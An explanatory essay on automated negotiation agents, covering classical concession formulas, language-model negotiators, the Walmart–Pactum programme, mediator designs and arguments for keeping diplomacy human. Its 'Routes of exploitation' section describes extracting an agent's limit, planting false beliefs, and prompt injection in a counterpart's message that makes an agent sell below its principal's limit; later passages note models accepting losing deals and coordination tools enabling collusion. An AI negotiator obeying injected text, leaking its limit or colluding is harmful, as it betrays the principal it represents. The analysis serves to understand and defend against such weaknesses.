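# Automated Negotiation Agents and Their Vulnerability to Adversarial Manipulation

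## How an automated negotiator works

An automated negotiation agent is a computer program that bargains on someone's behalf. It makes offers, evaluates the other side's offers, and often has the authority to close a deal. The person, firm or state it represents is its principal. The other side is its counterpart, which may be a person or another program. The agents of the 1990s exchanged only numbers. Most new ones are language-model agents, which run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. This lets them accompany their offers with arguments, explanations and pleas in ordinary prose.

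Much of the bargaining that suits such programs is routine. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) describes American freight brokerages, the middlemen between shippers and truckers, which negotiate thousands of haulage rates a day as market prices change. An older paper, *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 1998), bases its agents on how British Telecom prepared a quotation for a customer's network. A sales agent bargained with a customer-service agent, which also bargained with a design agent over time and quality, and with outside firms that checked the customer's credit.

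### Limits, surplus and the room for a deal

Suppose a seller will accept no less than 60 for a used machine and a buyer will pay no more than 100. These figures are their reservation values, or limits, meaning the worst terms each would accept. Any price between 60 and 100 leaves both better off than no deal, and that range is the zone of possible agreement. The surplus is the total gain from a deal compared with no deal, here 100 − 60 = 40.

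If the seller's limit is s, the buyer's is b and the price is p, the seller gains p − s and the buyer gains b − p. These gains add up to b − s whatever the price, so the price only determines how the two sides split that total. If the seller's limit is 60 and the buyer's is 100, a price of 80 gives each side 20, while a price of 95 gives the seller 35 and the buyer 5.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) uses this game in its experiments and keeps each side's limit private. This makes the game hard, because neither side can tell at the outset how wide the zone is or whether it exists. If the seller's limit were 100 and the buyer's 60, no price would suit both, and the right result would be no deal. An agent therefore has to refuse every price on the wrong side of its principal's limit and get as much as it can on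 the right side. Bergemann and colleagues score these two abilities separately, since two agents that both respect their limits can still gain very different amounts. They also score how many of the possible deals an agent closes.

Most real contracts cover more than price. The British Telecom agents, for example, also bargained over delivery times, quality and the penalty for breach. To evaluate an offer with several issues, an agent gives each issue a weight, scores the proposed value on each issue between 0 and 1, and adds up the weighted scores. If the buyer cares most about delivery and the seller cares most about price, each can concede on the other's priority and so increase the surplus they divide. The single-price case is still enough to show where an agent can go wrong.

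### Taking turns

Nearly all of these systems use some form of the alternating-offers protocol, in which two sides take turns proposing terms until one accepts, one walks away or the deadline passes. In the version that Faratin and colleagues described, an offer binds the side that made it until the counter-offer arrives, and the agents can send each other only a set of values within the permitted ranges or the word "accept" or "reject".

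What should happen when two clever bargainers take turns like this? Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model gives an answer for the case where both sides know everything about each other and delay costs them something. Let d be a side's discount factor, so that with d = 0.9 a gain that comes one round later is worth nine tenths as much. The game then has a single equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither side can profitably depart at any point, and in it the side that makes the first offer takes this share of the surplus:

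(1 − d₂) / (1 − d₁d₂)

The factor d₁ belongs to the side that opens and d₂ to the side that replies. If the seller opens and both factors are 0.9, the seller gets about 53% of the surplus, or 21 of the 40. If the seller is less patient, with a factor of 0.8, its share falls to about 36%, or 14. In this model, a side gets a larger share the more patient it is, and the parties agree at once because neither has anything to find out. This result no longer holds when the parties' limits are private. Offers then carry information as well as terms, and an agent needs a practical rule for how fast to concede.

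### The classical agent

A classical agent, one that works by explicit rules and numbers, has three parts. An offer rule chooses the agent's next offer. An acceptance rule decides whether to accept the opponent's current offer. An opponent model estimates the opponent's preferences, limit or strategy from its offers.

The best-known offer rule is the time-dependent one of Faratin and colleagues. For a seller it runs:

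price(t) = min + (1 − α(t)) × (max − min)

α(t) = k + (1 − k) × (t/T)^(1/β)

Here min is the seller's limit, max is the highest price it would consider asking, t is the current round and T is the deadline. α(t) is the fraction of the range that the seller has conceded so far. It starts at k, a constant between 0 and 1 that sets the opening offer, and reaches 1 at the deadline. With k = 0, the seller opens at max. A buyer does the reverse, raising its bids from a low opening offer towards its own limit.

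All the character of the rule sits in β. When β equals 1 the seller gives up the same amount each round. A β below 1 gives what the literature calls a Boulware agent, which holds firm until the deadline is close and then drops quickly. A β above 1 gives a Conceder, which makes most of its concessions in the first few rounds. For a seller with a limit of 60, a top price of 120, ten rounds and k = 0, the formula produces these asking prices, to the nearest whole number:

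| Round | β = 0.2 (Boulware) | β = 1 (linear) | β = 5 (Conceder) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 120 | 114 | 82 |
| 5 | 118 | 90 | 68 |
| 9 | 85 | 66 | 61 |
| 10 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

As the bottom row shows, the seller asks for its bare limit at the deadline, however tough it looks in the middle rounds, because the rule sets that as the final offer. Faratin and colleagues remark that the Boulware tactic relies on a narrow range, in which the final offer hardly differs from the first. The range here is wide, so a buyer who knows the deadline and can wait until then gets the machine for 60.

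The acceptance rule is simpler. The agent accepts an offer if it is at least as good as the one it is about to make. Suppose the linear seller receives a bid of 85 just before round 5, when it is about to ask 90. It refuses the bid and asks 90. If the buyer repeats 85 a round later, the seller accepts because it was about to ask 84. Its planned ask fell only because time passed, not because it learned anything about the buyer.

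Faratin and colleagues also describe agents that respond to inputs other than time. Some concede faster as a resource runs out, such as the number of other parties still bargaining with them. Others imitate the other side, so a seller matches a 5% concession with one of its own. The researchers recommend imitation as protection against exploitation when the agent is under no great pressure to settle. A designer can also combine tactics by weighting them. If the time rule gives a price of 100, the imitation rule gives 92, and the time rule has three times the weight, the seller asks 98.

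The imitation rule responds to what the counterpart does without estimating what the counterpart wants. Opponent models, which mostly came later, add that estimate. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Hindriks and Tykhonov that uses Bayesian learning. The agent starts with several hypotheses about how the counterpart weighs the issues and updates their probabilities after each new bid. Agents in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, a standing tournament for such programs, use similar estimates to adjust how quickly they concede. With a good model, an agent can use the same estimates to find trades that help both sides and to judge how far the counterpart will concede.

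### What changes with a language model

Developers have long wanted automated negotiators to use ordinary language. Lewis et al. (2017) trained neural networks end to end to bargain over bundles of items, so one system learned both what to say and what to settle for. He et al. (2018) separated these tasks, using one module to choose the bargaining move and another to put it into words. These systems had a narrow linguistic range, as Bergemann et al. note, and large language models removed that restriction.

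*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, a test platform that set the pattern for much later work. Each model receives a private text that gives its role, resources and goal. The models then exchange messages with labelled fields for the proposed trade, the accompanying talk and private reasoning. The platform deletes the private fields before it passes a message on. In one game, a seller has a production cost of 40 and a buyer is willing to pay up to 60, and neither knows the other's figure. Most pairs settled below the midpoint of 50. GPT-4, the strongest buyer of the four models tested, paid 41 on average, which left the sellers about 1 of the 20 units of surplus.

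Nobody had attacked those sellers. Part of the problem was that GPT-3.5, in a fifth of its games of this kind, appeared to take its production cost of 40 as the price it was supposed to get. In a different game, where two players split 100 dollars, GPT-4 opened with an even split, received a muddled and illegal reply from GPT-3.5, recognised the mistake, and raised its offer to 60 anyway. These models date from 2023, and current ones are far better at following the rules of a game. The results still show that an agent can give away nearly everything with no adversary present, so a bad outcome is not by itself evidence of manipulation.

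More fundamentally, language-model agents differ from classical agents in how they take in information. A classical agent stores the seller's minimum price and the counterpart's offer as numbers in separate variables and compares them. No offer can change the minimum or make the program print it. A language-model agent receives both its principal's instructions ("do not sell below 60") and the counterpart's messages as text, and the model generates its next words from the whole sequence. Markers show who each passage came from, and developers train models to give the principal's instructions priority. But that priority is a learned tendency, and nothing in the program enforces it the way a classical agent's numerical comparison enforces the minimum.

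Secrecy changes for the same reason. A classical agent keeps its limit private because it has no means of stating it, whereas a language-model agent could reveal its limit in any sentence it writes. Bianchi and colleagues print a private reasoning field in which GPT-4 decides to disclose a little to build trust, while "careful not to reveal too much". It then tells the other player that it has a decent amount of the resource, without giving the exact number. That choice was sensible enough, but the number stayed private because of the model's judgement at that moment.

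Offers also come with arguments. A buyer can now say that a competitor is selling the same machine for 65, that the market has collapsed, or that a child is ill. Some of these claims are true and should change the price, so an agent that ignored them all would negotiate worse. Mixing offers with other text also makes it unclear what counts as an offer. "Machines like this go for about 70" could be a bid, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. Bergemann and colleagues solve this problem by giving models separate commands for binding offers and for messages, so that only the offers can commit anyone.

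Developers train language models to be helpful and pleasant to the people they talk to, and in a negotiation an agent talks to its counterpart. Bergemann and colleagues report that even frontier models accept deals at a loss and fail to walk away when no profitable deal exists. They blame a mismatch between what bargaining demands and training that rewards "fluency and agreeableness". In their tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five frontier models, the most accommodating model got both the smallest share of the surplus and the fewest deals when it played the buyer. The best performer opened far above its cost and then conceded enough to close. These results are in the direction one would expect if agreeableness hurts bargaining, but they don't settle the cause, because five models are few and differ in many other ways.

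In the freight broker designed by Nguyen and colleagues, a fixed formula of the Faratin type determines every pricing decision, and the language model only puts the result into words. The formula sets β to 3 divided by the spread, which is the percentage gap between the lowest rate and the target rate for a load. With a 1.5% spread, β is 2 and the broker concedes quickly because there is little to negotiate over. With a 15% spread, β is 0.2 and the broker holds firm. If the market moves during the conversation, a naive formula could produce an offer worse than the one already made, which truckers would see as bad faith. The program therefore finds the point on the new curve that matches its last offer and continues from there, or keeps its offer unchanged if it has already conceded past the new target.

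One stated reason for this division of labour is that a language model in charge of prices is vulnerable to text in a trucker's message. On synthetic loads, the formula reached about the same savings and agreement rates as a 20-billion-parameter language model that set its own prices. Letting the model set the price therefore seems to add little when the two sides are haggling over one number. It is much less clear whether this holds for a contract with many issues, where the talk helps to discover what each side values.

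### Routes of exploitation

A counterpart exploits an agent when it uses a weakness in the agent to get better terms than the counterpart's real bargaining position would have earned. For example, a buyer who falsely claims that another machine is available at 65 exploits the agent's readiness to act on the claim, whereas mentioning a real alternative is ordinary hard bargaining. Some cases are less clear. Anchoring, the pull of an opening figure on the final terms, also works on people, and hardly anyone calls a high opening price an attack. The definition is still clear enough to tell the main routes of exploitation apart.

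One way to manipulate an agent is to extract its private information. In adversarial questioning, the counterpart asks questions, or makes test offers and watches the replies, until it learns the agent's limit or instructions. The agent can then do badly even if it follows its orders. For example, a selling agent may refuse every price below 60 and still get a poor deal because the buyer knows its limit.

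A counterpart can also plant false beliefs. A belief here is just a premise on which the agent's next offer depends, such as what the goods are worth, what rivals charge or how desperate the other side is. The agent still pursues its principal's interest, but with the wrong facts. How much this affects its offers depends on its credulity, meaning its readiness to act on false claims that it could doubt or check. Bianchi and colleagues found that a model raised its payoff by 20% against GPT-4 by pretending to be desperate, which took no technical skill.

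Overriding instructions goes further, because it replaces the agent's purpose rather than changing its picture of the world. This is usually done through prompt injection, in which a message contains text that the model treats as an instruction from its principal. The buyer's message makes the agent act as though the seller had ordered a sale at 45, without persuading it that 45 is a fair price. A classical agent is immune because its protocol has no message that could carry an order. The freight design of Nguyen and colleagues gets most of the same protection by preventing text from changing the formula, provided that the software reads the trucker's figures correctly.

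The last route is to learn the agent's habits, which requires no lies, questions or language. The linear seller in the table asks 114, then 108, then 102. A buyer who knows that the deadline is round 10 and guesses that the steps will stay equal can extend the line to 60, which is the agent's limit. This is opponent modelling used against the agent, and a fixed formula is if anything more exposed to it than a language model, because it repeats itself exactly. A firm may also run the same agent in thousands of negotiations, so a counterpart that loses the first few while studying the pattern can recover its losses later. Exploitability is the formal term for how much an agent loses to the opponent best suited to beating it, compared with a stated benchmark.

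The move from formulas to language models exposed agents to manipulation through text, but it may also have made their negotiating habits harder for opponents to infer.

In the machine sale, each side gains 20 at the midpoint price of 80. Suppose the buyer learns that the seller's limit is 60, offers 61 and declares the offer final. If the offer really is final, the seller's agent must choose between a gain of 1 and no gain, and an agent that considers only gains will accept. The buyer then gains 39 instead of 20.

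To get this result, the buyer must be able to hold to its offer as well as know the seller's limit. The buyer's own limit is 100, so it would still rather pay 80 than lose the machine, and a seller who doubts that 61 is final can answer with 80 and wait. The buyer may be able to hold to 61 because it moves last before a deadline, has a reputation to keep, or has handed the job to a program that cannot change the offer. A leaked limit does the most harm to an agent facing a counterpart that can hold to its offer, or to an agent that gives in just because an offer is called "final".

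The loss from extraction is also bounded. As long as the seller's agent keeps to its limit, the worst it can do is sell at 60 and gain nothing. False beliefs and overridden instructions can lead it to sell for less, since they can change the limit itself or switch off the check against it. A sale at 45 leaves the seller 15 worse off than keeping the machine. If the buyer valued the machine at only 50, there was no zone of possible agreement. The buyer gains 5 from the sale, but the two together are 10 worse off than with no deal.

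## The case for delegating negotiation to machines

People who favour automated negotiation argue that machines should handle deals that are too small or too numerous for people to spend time on. Firms have tried this for several years. Proponents also make the more ambitious claim that machines could help companies and states find agreements they now miss and keep agreements that now fall apart, though this use exists mostly as proposals.

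### Deals nobody has time to negotiate

Large companies buy from thousands of suppliers. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, they normally negotiate only with the major ones, typically a fifth of the total, who account for four fifths of the spending. The others, known as tail-end suppliers, get a standard take-it-or-leave-it contract. Procurement Magazine (2026), in a feature friendly to the negotiation company Pactum, attributes this to a shortage of staff and accepts that strategic suppliers and major contracts still need human judgment.

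One American cable distributor has tens of thousands of suppliers, and some of its deals are worth only $10,000 a year. A 3% saving on such a deal is $300, which would not pay for much of a buyer's time. A program that can hold 2,000 conversations at once can still negotiate for it. The program doesn't have to bargain as well as a skilled buyer, because otherwise nobody would bargain. The case for delegating small deals is therefore hard to dispute in principle, but how much the bargaining earns in practice remains an open question.

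Walmart's use of Pactum is the best-documented case. Pactum is a Californian start-up whose co-founder, Martin Rand, got the idea while studying negotiation at Harvard (Fortune, 2021). Walmart's managers first choose which suppliers to approach and list the trades they would accept. Walmart might pay sooner in return for a lower price, promise 60 days' written notice before ending a contract, or buy more of the supplier's products. Pactum's chatbot then negotiates without the managers, presenting the options to a person at the supplier, who can make a counteroffer.

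A buyer and a supplier can both gain by trading earlier payment for a discount. If a supplier borrows at 12% a year and Walmart at 5%, payment 35 days sooner is worth about 1.15% of the invoice to the supplier and costs Walmart about 0.48%. Any discount between those two figures leaves both better off.

Pactum said in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Walmart now using AI for some vendor deals* that by 2023 it had closed deals with 68% of the Walmart suppliers it approached, at an average saving of 3%. These suppliers sold Walmart equipment such as shopping carts and office supplies. Lidovky.cz's *Umělá inteligence nahrazuje už i nákupčí. S revolucí začal řetězec Walmart*, a Czech report that relays Bloomberg, attributes the same figures to Walmart and counts the savings from the programme's start in late 2021. MIT Sloan Management Review reports higher savings of 7% to 10%, by which time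 the programme had expanded to mid-tier suppliers and more countries. The difference might come from the wider range of suppliers or from a different way of counting.

Walmart International's gain of 5% or more on over $7 billion of spending is often confused with these figures. That total covers all its automated negotiation, including electronic auctions in which suppliers underbid one another, so it is weak evidence of how well the chatbot performs.

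All these numbers come from the companies or from researchers who worked closely with them. Two of the four people who wrote the Harvard Business Review account of the programme were Walmart employees. Prices also move for reasons unrelated to bargaining, so a stronger test would assign suppliers at random to the chatbot or the usual contract and compare the resulting terms.

The suppliers seem to have liked it. In follow-up surveys, 67% found the system easy to use and 83% liked being able to make a counteroffer. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reports that about three quarters preferred the chatbot to a person and that deals closed in days instead of weeks. These firms want Walmart's orders, so some were probably being polite. But many had never had a chance to negotiate with Walmart before, so it isn't surprising that they welcomed one.

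Newer figures are stronger evidence of wider use than of better terms. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that Walmart's system now settles replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin items without human approval. At the shipping company Maersk, a person approves the final agreement. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) repeats Pactum's statement that Walmart has used Pactum's bots to extend payment terms across thousands of suppliers. On *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous*, an undated page for customers, Pactum claims more than 50 large clients, $55 billion of spending under management and typical cost reductions of 1% to 7%.

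Pactum also advertises an average payment extension of 35 days at Walmart, again with 68% of suppliers agreeing. This reverses the payment trade described above. At the same borrowing rates, the delay costs the supplier more than it saves Walmart, so on its own it shrinks the surplus. It makes sense as part of a package if the supplier gets something it values more in return, such as larger orders. A saving for the buyer is therefore not necessarily a gain from better bargaining, and the published results cover only the buyer's side.

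The Walmart system, like the freight broker of Nguyen and colleagues, did not let a language model set the terms. Mary Lacity, a University of Arkansas professor who co-wrote the Harvard Business Review account, warned in 2023 against comparing Pactum with ChatGPT, because Pactum's program "will not generate options beyond what the buyer deems acceptable". The system's early record is therefore much stronger evidence for automation within fixed bounds than for letting a language model decide what to accept.

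INSEAD Knowledge's *The Power of AI to Shape Negotiations* describes full automation as confined to small, repetitive deals with few issues, partly to limit losses. A firm can absorb a bad contract for shopping carts, for example. The modest claim for delegation depends on losses staying small as much as on the shortage of buyers.

### Finding agreements that people miss

Big negotiations are better staffed, but they can still miss good deals because there are too many combinations to examine or because the parties are afraid to reveal what they want. Ten issues with five possible settings each allow nearly ten million packages, and a human team will look at only a handful. INSEAD Knowledge suggests that a machine could handle all the issues together and act as a "black box" to which both sides confide their interests without either learning the other's limits.

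Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society might prepare for advanced AI, has developed the ambitious claim furthest. Its *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that negotiations often miss the best outcome when time is short, the parties are many or information is hard to share. The leading example is a race between AI laboratories or nations that would all prefer to go slower. Software could search many possible agreements and examine how different coalitions would view each one. Forethought expects the market to build such tools eventually, but wants people to build them sooner because it thinks even a few months' lead could matter if the tools arrive before the dangers they are meant to manage.

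Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a fuller design, in which each principal has its own program that reads the background documents and asks about whatever it cannot infer. This step, which researchers call preference elicitation, matters because people seldom know their own trade-offs in advance. A firm may ask for the lowest price and discover, when questioned, that it would pay 4% more to avoid late deliveries. Forethought imagines using interviews and, with consent, software that infers a person's preferences from browsing history and social media.

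The program then negotiates, checks with its principal when it is unsure about an important point, and returns with a proposal and an analysis of what it would take to get more. Forethought calls it a delegate, but the principal still decides on the result, so the program commits its principal to less than Walmart's chatbot does.

In Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), the delegates talk through a neutral mediator, another program run by a trusted third party. The mediator receives each party's private information, keeps it from the others, and looks for deals that all of them would approve. Forethought describes finding complicated bargains "in minutes" this way. For high-stakes negotiations, it suggests cryptographic protection and code that anyone can inspect.

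Forethought acknowledges that the security needed for high-stakes use does not exist, and that nobody knows how to make a system reliably serve its principal's real interests instead of telling the principal pleasant things. Its suggested first projects include negotiating office temperature. Using the same company's model for both delegates and the mediator also creates a risk, because a blind spot in that model affects all three and the delegates will not correct each other.

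### Why a mediator cannot simply ask

Even if a mediator never leaks anything, buyers and sellers can still have a reason to lie to it about their limits. Suppose it proposes a price halfway between the limits they report. A buyer who is willing to pay 100 but reports 80 will get a lower price, provided the deal still goes through. The seller has the same reason to overstate its minimum price.

The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure fully solves this problem. Their theorem covers one buyer and one seller, each of whom knows only its own reservation value. The two values are independent, and their possible ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure beforehand that a deal is possible. No procedure can then guarantee a trade whenever the buyer's value is higher than the seller's, provided that both sides act in their own interest, neither expects to lose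 by taking part, and no outsider adds money.

The result applies to haggling, auctions and conversations with an intelligent mediator. Every procedure has a simpler equivalent that produces the same outcome, in which both sides report their values and have no reason to lie. Making the mediator more intelligent therefore does not change the limit.

Let the buyer's value v and the seller's value c each be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A mediator can get honest reports by charging the buyer the seller's reported value and paying the seller the buyer's reported value. Each party's report then affects only whether the trade happens, not the price that party faces, so neither can gain by lying. But the mediator collects c and pays out v, losing v − c on every trade. Averaged over all pairs, including those that don't trade, the loss is 1/6, which equals the entire average surplus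 from trade. No smaller subsidy would make every mutually beneficial trade happen.

Without a subsidy the mediator has to give some deals up. Write g for the gain v − c. To keep buyers honest, the mediator can collect only 2v − 1 on average where it might have hoped for v, because a buyer with a high value must do at least as well by telling the truth as by posing as one with a low value. To keep sellers honest it must pay 2c where it might have paid c. Each trade therefore adds 2g − 1 to its budget on average, which is negative for small gains. If it allows only trades with a gain of at least t, its budget comes to:

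∫ from t to 1 of (2g − 1)(1 − g) dg = (2/3)(1 − t)²(t − 1/4)

The factor 1 − g reflects the fact that large gains are rarer than small ones. The budget is negative for any t below 1/4 and balances exactly at 1/4. The best mediator that pays its own way therefore arranges a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The surplus it captures is:

∫ from 1/4 to 1 of g(1 − g) dg = 9/64

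The full surplus is 1/6, so the mediator captures 27/32 of it, or about 84%. Seven out of every sixteen pairs who could have gained from a trade don't make one, but they would have gained less than the pairs who do trade.

Suppose the seller's value is 0.6 and the buyer's is 0.8. Both tell the mediator the truth, but it must refuse to arrange the trade even though it can see a gain of 0.2. If it relented, future parties would expect it to relent and would start to shade their reports, which can also block trades. For example, if the mediator merely split the difference between the reports, then in the equilibrium that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson described in 1983, this seller would report 0.65 and this buyer about 0.62, and the deal would fail anyway. The rule is awkward for a mediator built on a language model trained to be helpful, since it requires the mediator to withhold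 help that both sides want.

The theorem does not apply if a machine intermediary can verify the parties' values instead of relying on their reports. If it can read the seller's cost accounts and the buyer's rival quotations, and confirm that they are genuine, neither party gains by lying. The intermediary can then arrange every worthwhile trade at a price between the two values. Even partial verification helps. A mediator that can certify that the seller's value is below 0.7 and the buyer's is above 0.7 can propose 0.7 without further information. Questioning alone helps only to the extent that it reliably exposes lies.

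Some negotiating limits can't be checked against records. A government's limit in a border dispute, for example, depends on what its leaders would endure, which they may not know themselves. A principal can also give its own delegate a false limit, which the delegate then passes on without detecting the error. Verification is therefore likely to work best for commercial deals with documented costs, and worst for the diplomatic bargains that make the ambitious claim for delegation so attractive.

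Forethought acknowledges that lying to the mediator will sometimes benefit a party unless the designers give up many good deals. It hopes for a design in which lying rarely helps, or in which the parties cannot easily tell when it does. That hope is reasonable, because the theorem assumes parties who calculate perfectly and negotiate over one good. Repeated dealings and reputation can make honesty more beneficial, and economists have shown that linking many separate decisions can recover much of the lost surplus. The theorem applies to human negotiators too, so it isn't a reason to prefer them. A machine could be far from perfect and still beat ordinary haggling, but nobody has shown that one does so in a high-stakes negotiation.

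### Checking that the other side keeps its word

Some agreements fail because each side expects the other to cheat, even though both know a good deal exists. Forethought proposes confidential monitoring to address this. Two organisations jointly engage an AI auditor and agree on the questions it will answer. The auditor reads all of one side's data and requests anything that seems missing. It then reports its conclusions to both sides, along with how much it trusts the access it had, and the operators delete the data.

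A human inspector remembers what they see at a weapons site. A program that reports only whether the site complies, and keeps no other information, could inspect sites where a state would never admit a foreign inspector. The same program could also check values before a deal, which would provide the verification the mediator needs.

Forethought rates this as one of its harder proposals. Forged files can fool an auditor that sees only files, and generative AI has made convincing forgeries easy to make. The auditor may need cameras, or even robots that visit the premises, to confirm that the records describe something real. Forethought suggests starting with legal and financial audits and supply chain checks, where the law and existing records already make some lies risky. A treaty inspector would not have this large advantage.

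### Who would gain most

If competent machine negotiators cost little to run, the people and states that now have no skilled negotiator should gain the most. Wealthy people hire agents and lawyers, large firms employ buyers, and great powers send big delegations. Everyone else bargains alone or accepts the terms on offer. Raja Mohan suggests in *AI is changing national security bureaucracy* that a delegation of five with its own AI systems could possibly match the analysis and drafting of a mission of fifty. A small country could then propose terms instead of only reacting to them.

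Raja Mohan is talking about preparation, though, and would leave persuasion and political judgment to diplomats. Foreign ministries are already adopting such tools, and he expects the gap between prepared and unprepared diplomatic services to widen. So the tools may help only the small states that organise early.

Access to an agent also does not ensure that it is better than the counterpart's. If both sides have equally good agents, they may find more deals, but neither has a clear reason to expect a larger share. Forethought worries that tools that need a lot of computing power will by default help the rich first. INSEAD Knowledge adds that powerful clients may impose their choice of agent on smaller partners. Walmart's programme fits both that worry and the access argument, because small suppliers got a negotiation they had never had, but with a machine that Walmart chose and instructed.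 An agent working for the supplier would test the access argument more fairly, but experiments have only begun to measure whether ordinary users gain from having one.

### Collusion and other misuse

The surplus from a deal includes only the parties' gains. Two firms that agree to raise prices, for example, create a surplus for themselves at their customers' expense. Forethought warns that coordination tools, especially confidential ones, could enable price-setting, crime rings and even coup plots, and that AI companies could use them to collude against the rest of society. It also warns that small cliques could take power and hold it. Tools that make commitments binding also make extortion more effective, because they let people make threats they cannot withdraw. They could also lock in choices that people later regret.

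These dangers are hard to separate from the benefits. Cartels have the same problems as treaty partners. Their members misstate their costs and secretly undercut the agreed price. An intermediary that verified costs and caught cheating would therefore strengthen a cartel just as it would strengthen an arms agreement. Keeping the members' information confidential would also make the cartel harder for the authorities to find.

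Forethought replies that the benefits are very large and that others will build the technology anyway, probably with less care. It favours the versions that are hardest to abuse, such as open facilitation within groups, and says its overall judgment is uncertain. The reply is more convincing for those versions than for the confidential mediator. A confidential mediator can refuse to serve a cartel only if someone outside the deal can find out what kind of agreement it is arranging, and the parties then have to trust that outsider with some of the information they wanted to keep secret.

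## The case for leaving high-stakes bargaining to people

Most people who want to keep diplomacy under human control accept machines as advisers, which make recommendations and leave the decisions to a person. They object to machines acting as delegates, which make offers and commit the party they represent, in negotiations where a mistake could lead to deaths or the loss of territory. Some of these critics use AI heavily in their own work.

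In his *Statement by Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan* (2025) to the UN Security Council, Singapore's foreign minister argued that diplomacy and deterrence have depended for eighty years on the assumption that the other side is another human intelligence "with a brain and a heart". In his view, a state that hands its strategic decisions to an AI system removes the inhibitions and the instinctive value for life that its rivals were counting on. He thought this could affect even nuclear deterrence. He also recommended AI for early warning of conflicts, peacekeeping patrols and aid distribution.

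A few months later he built himself an assistant, which he described in *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Speech at AI Engineer Singapore* (2026). It runs free software on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist's computer. Balakrishnan, a retired eye surgeon, sends it typed or spoken messages over WhatsApp. It searches a store of speeches and transcripts he has selected, and a language model drafts briefs, speeches and answers to parliamentary questions. He was visiting twelve countries that month and wanted facts about each at hand.

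The assistant doesn't negotiate with anyone, and Balakrishnan gives it only public material, so a hacker would get little beyond his phone number and some summaries of foreign policy. Keeping secrets from an assistant prevents it from leaking a negotiating limit, but also leaves it unable to give much advice about one.

### What foreign ministries do with AI now

Most present uses of AI in diplomacy are clerical. *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (Slunkin, 2025), a paper by a former diplomat for Harvard's Belfer Center, describes a British Foreign Office tool that drafts replies to emails about lost passports and marriage documents for officers to approve or edit. Ukraine's foreign ministry has an AI spokesperson, Victoria Shi, who delivers consular statements. In a use closer to peacemaking, according to a 2026 opinion column in Mint, the United Nations gathered the views of thousands of citizens during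 the 2020 Libyan peace process through a platform that ran on basic mobile phones.

Help with the bargaining itself is newer. *Diplomacy and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), from the German foreign-policy institute SWP, explores it through two case studies. The first covers a customs union that Germany and Austria negotiated in 1930–31 and gave up after other countries intervened. After studying the official files, SWP's researchers concluded that software could have helped the German side plan its strategy by generating a range of scenarios. In the second, a pilot project with the German foreign ministry, they tried to predict how states would behave in the UN General Assembly over a cybercrime resolution, but called the results "still too vague". Prediction was the harder test because the outcome of the customs union talks was already known. Both studies predate today's language models,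 so they provide little evidence of what an adviser could do now.

Slunkin expects diplomats to rehearse against a simulated counterpart, and eventually to have two agents play out a negotiation thousands of times. He imagines the software reporting that offering a certain package and mentioning a 1963 treaty raises the likelihood of a deal by 34 percent. That figure would describe the simulated negotiators, and nobody could check it against the real ones because the real negotiation happens only once.

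A minister with ten minutes to decide may still find such a precise number hard to reject. Raja Mohan, whose column welcomed AI as a help to small delegations, also warned that the temptation to let these systems decide will grow. Rules that limit these systems to giving advice are therefore easier to write than to follow in a crisis.

### No court and no refund

Suppose a purchasing agent negotiates 100 deals of equal size, saving its firm 3% on 99 of them and losing the full value of the other. The firm still comes out nearly 2% ahead. A government negotiating a border can't offset a disastrous agreement with small gains on 99 others, and it can't sue to recover its losses if the other side cheats.

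International law binds states, but SWP points out that no global authority can punish those that break it. Force and sanctions therefore remain implicit threats during negotiations. SWP also discusses Cardinal Richelieu's idea of continual negotiation, in which changed circumstances can undo any settlement and restart talks. So a government can sometimes reopen a bad treaty, though the other side may already hold the disputed territory by then.

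Human negotiators fail at this too. The Germans and Austrians feared outside intervention from the start and could not prevent it. The machine's rate of serious mistakes should be compared with that of real diplomats, who get tired, misread people and believe lies. But centuries of history give at least some idea of how diplomats fail, and machines have no such record. This is a good reason for caution now, though it would weaken if machines built up a record in lower-stakes talks.

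### Aims that emerge during the talks

A government may not know its own limit when talks begin, and the subject of the negotiation can change along the way. According to SWP, a party may link the dispute to another one, bring in more countries, make new demands or move the talks to a different institution. Slunkin adds that diplomats negotiate with their own side at the same time, because other officials have to approve the result.

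Suppose a government orders its agent to keep a border town. During the talks, the neighbour offers to guarantee the water supply from the town's reservoir, and the cabinet realises that it mostly cared about the water. A classical agent with a weight for the town and none for the water can't score this offer. A language-model agent could notice the problem and ask for instructions, as Forethought's proposed delegates would. The cabinet would then make the political choice itself, which fits SWP's view that handing such value judgements to an AI system would be a mistake. But the agent might still treat a question of value as a technical detail and not ask.

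Ambassadors also work from instructions. Raja Mohan notes that the telegraph let governments direct their envoys in real time and reduced the independence of plenipotentiaries, the envoys with full power to sign. A machine that refers every new question to its principal is similar to an ambassador with a telephone. The argument is therefore a much stronger objection to giving a machine broad authority than to using one in negotiations. But the principal delegates less work the more often the machine has to ask.

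### Who answers for the deal

Balakrishnan's rule for people in authority is that "you can delegate work – you cannot delegate accountability", and he says they can't delegate understanding either. A minister who signs a treaty has to defend its concessions in parliament and answer for them if the treaty fails. That is hard to do well if the minister signed because a program reported that these were the best terms available.

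Taken literally, the rule doesn't forbid machine delegates. Ministers already answer for what their ambassadors agree to and sign long texts that other people wrote, so they could also answer for what a program agrees to (who is legally bound is a separate matter). A human envoy adds a second responsible person. A parliamentary committee can ask the ambassador why one concession was worth another, and the ambassador can refuse an order or resign over it. A language model has no career at stake, and although it can produce an explanation when asked, the explanation may not match whatever led to the offer.

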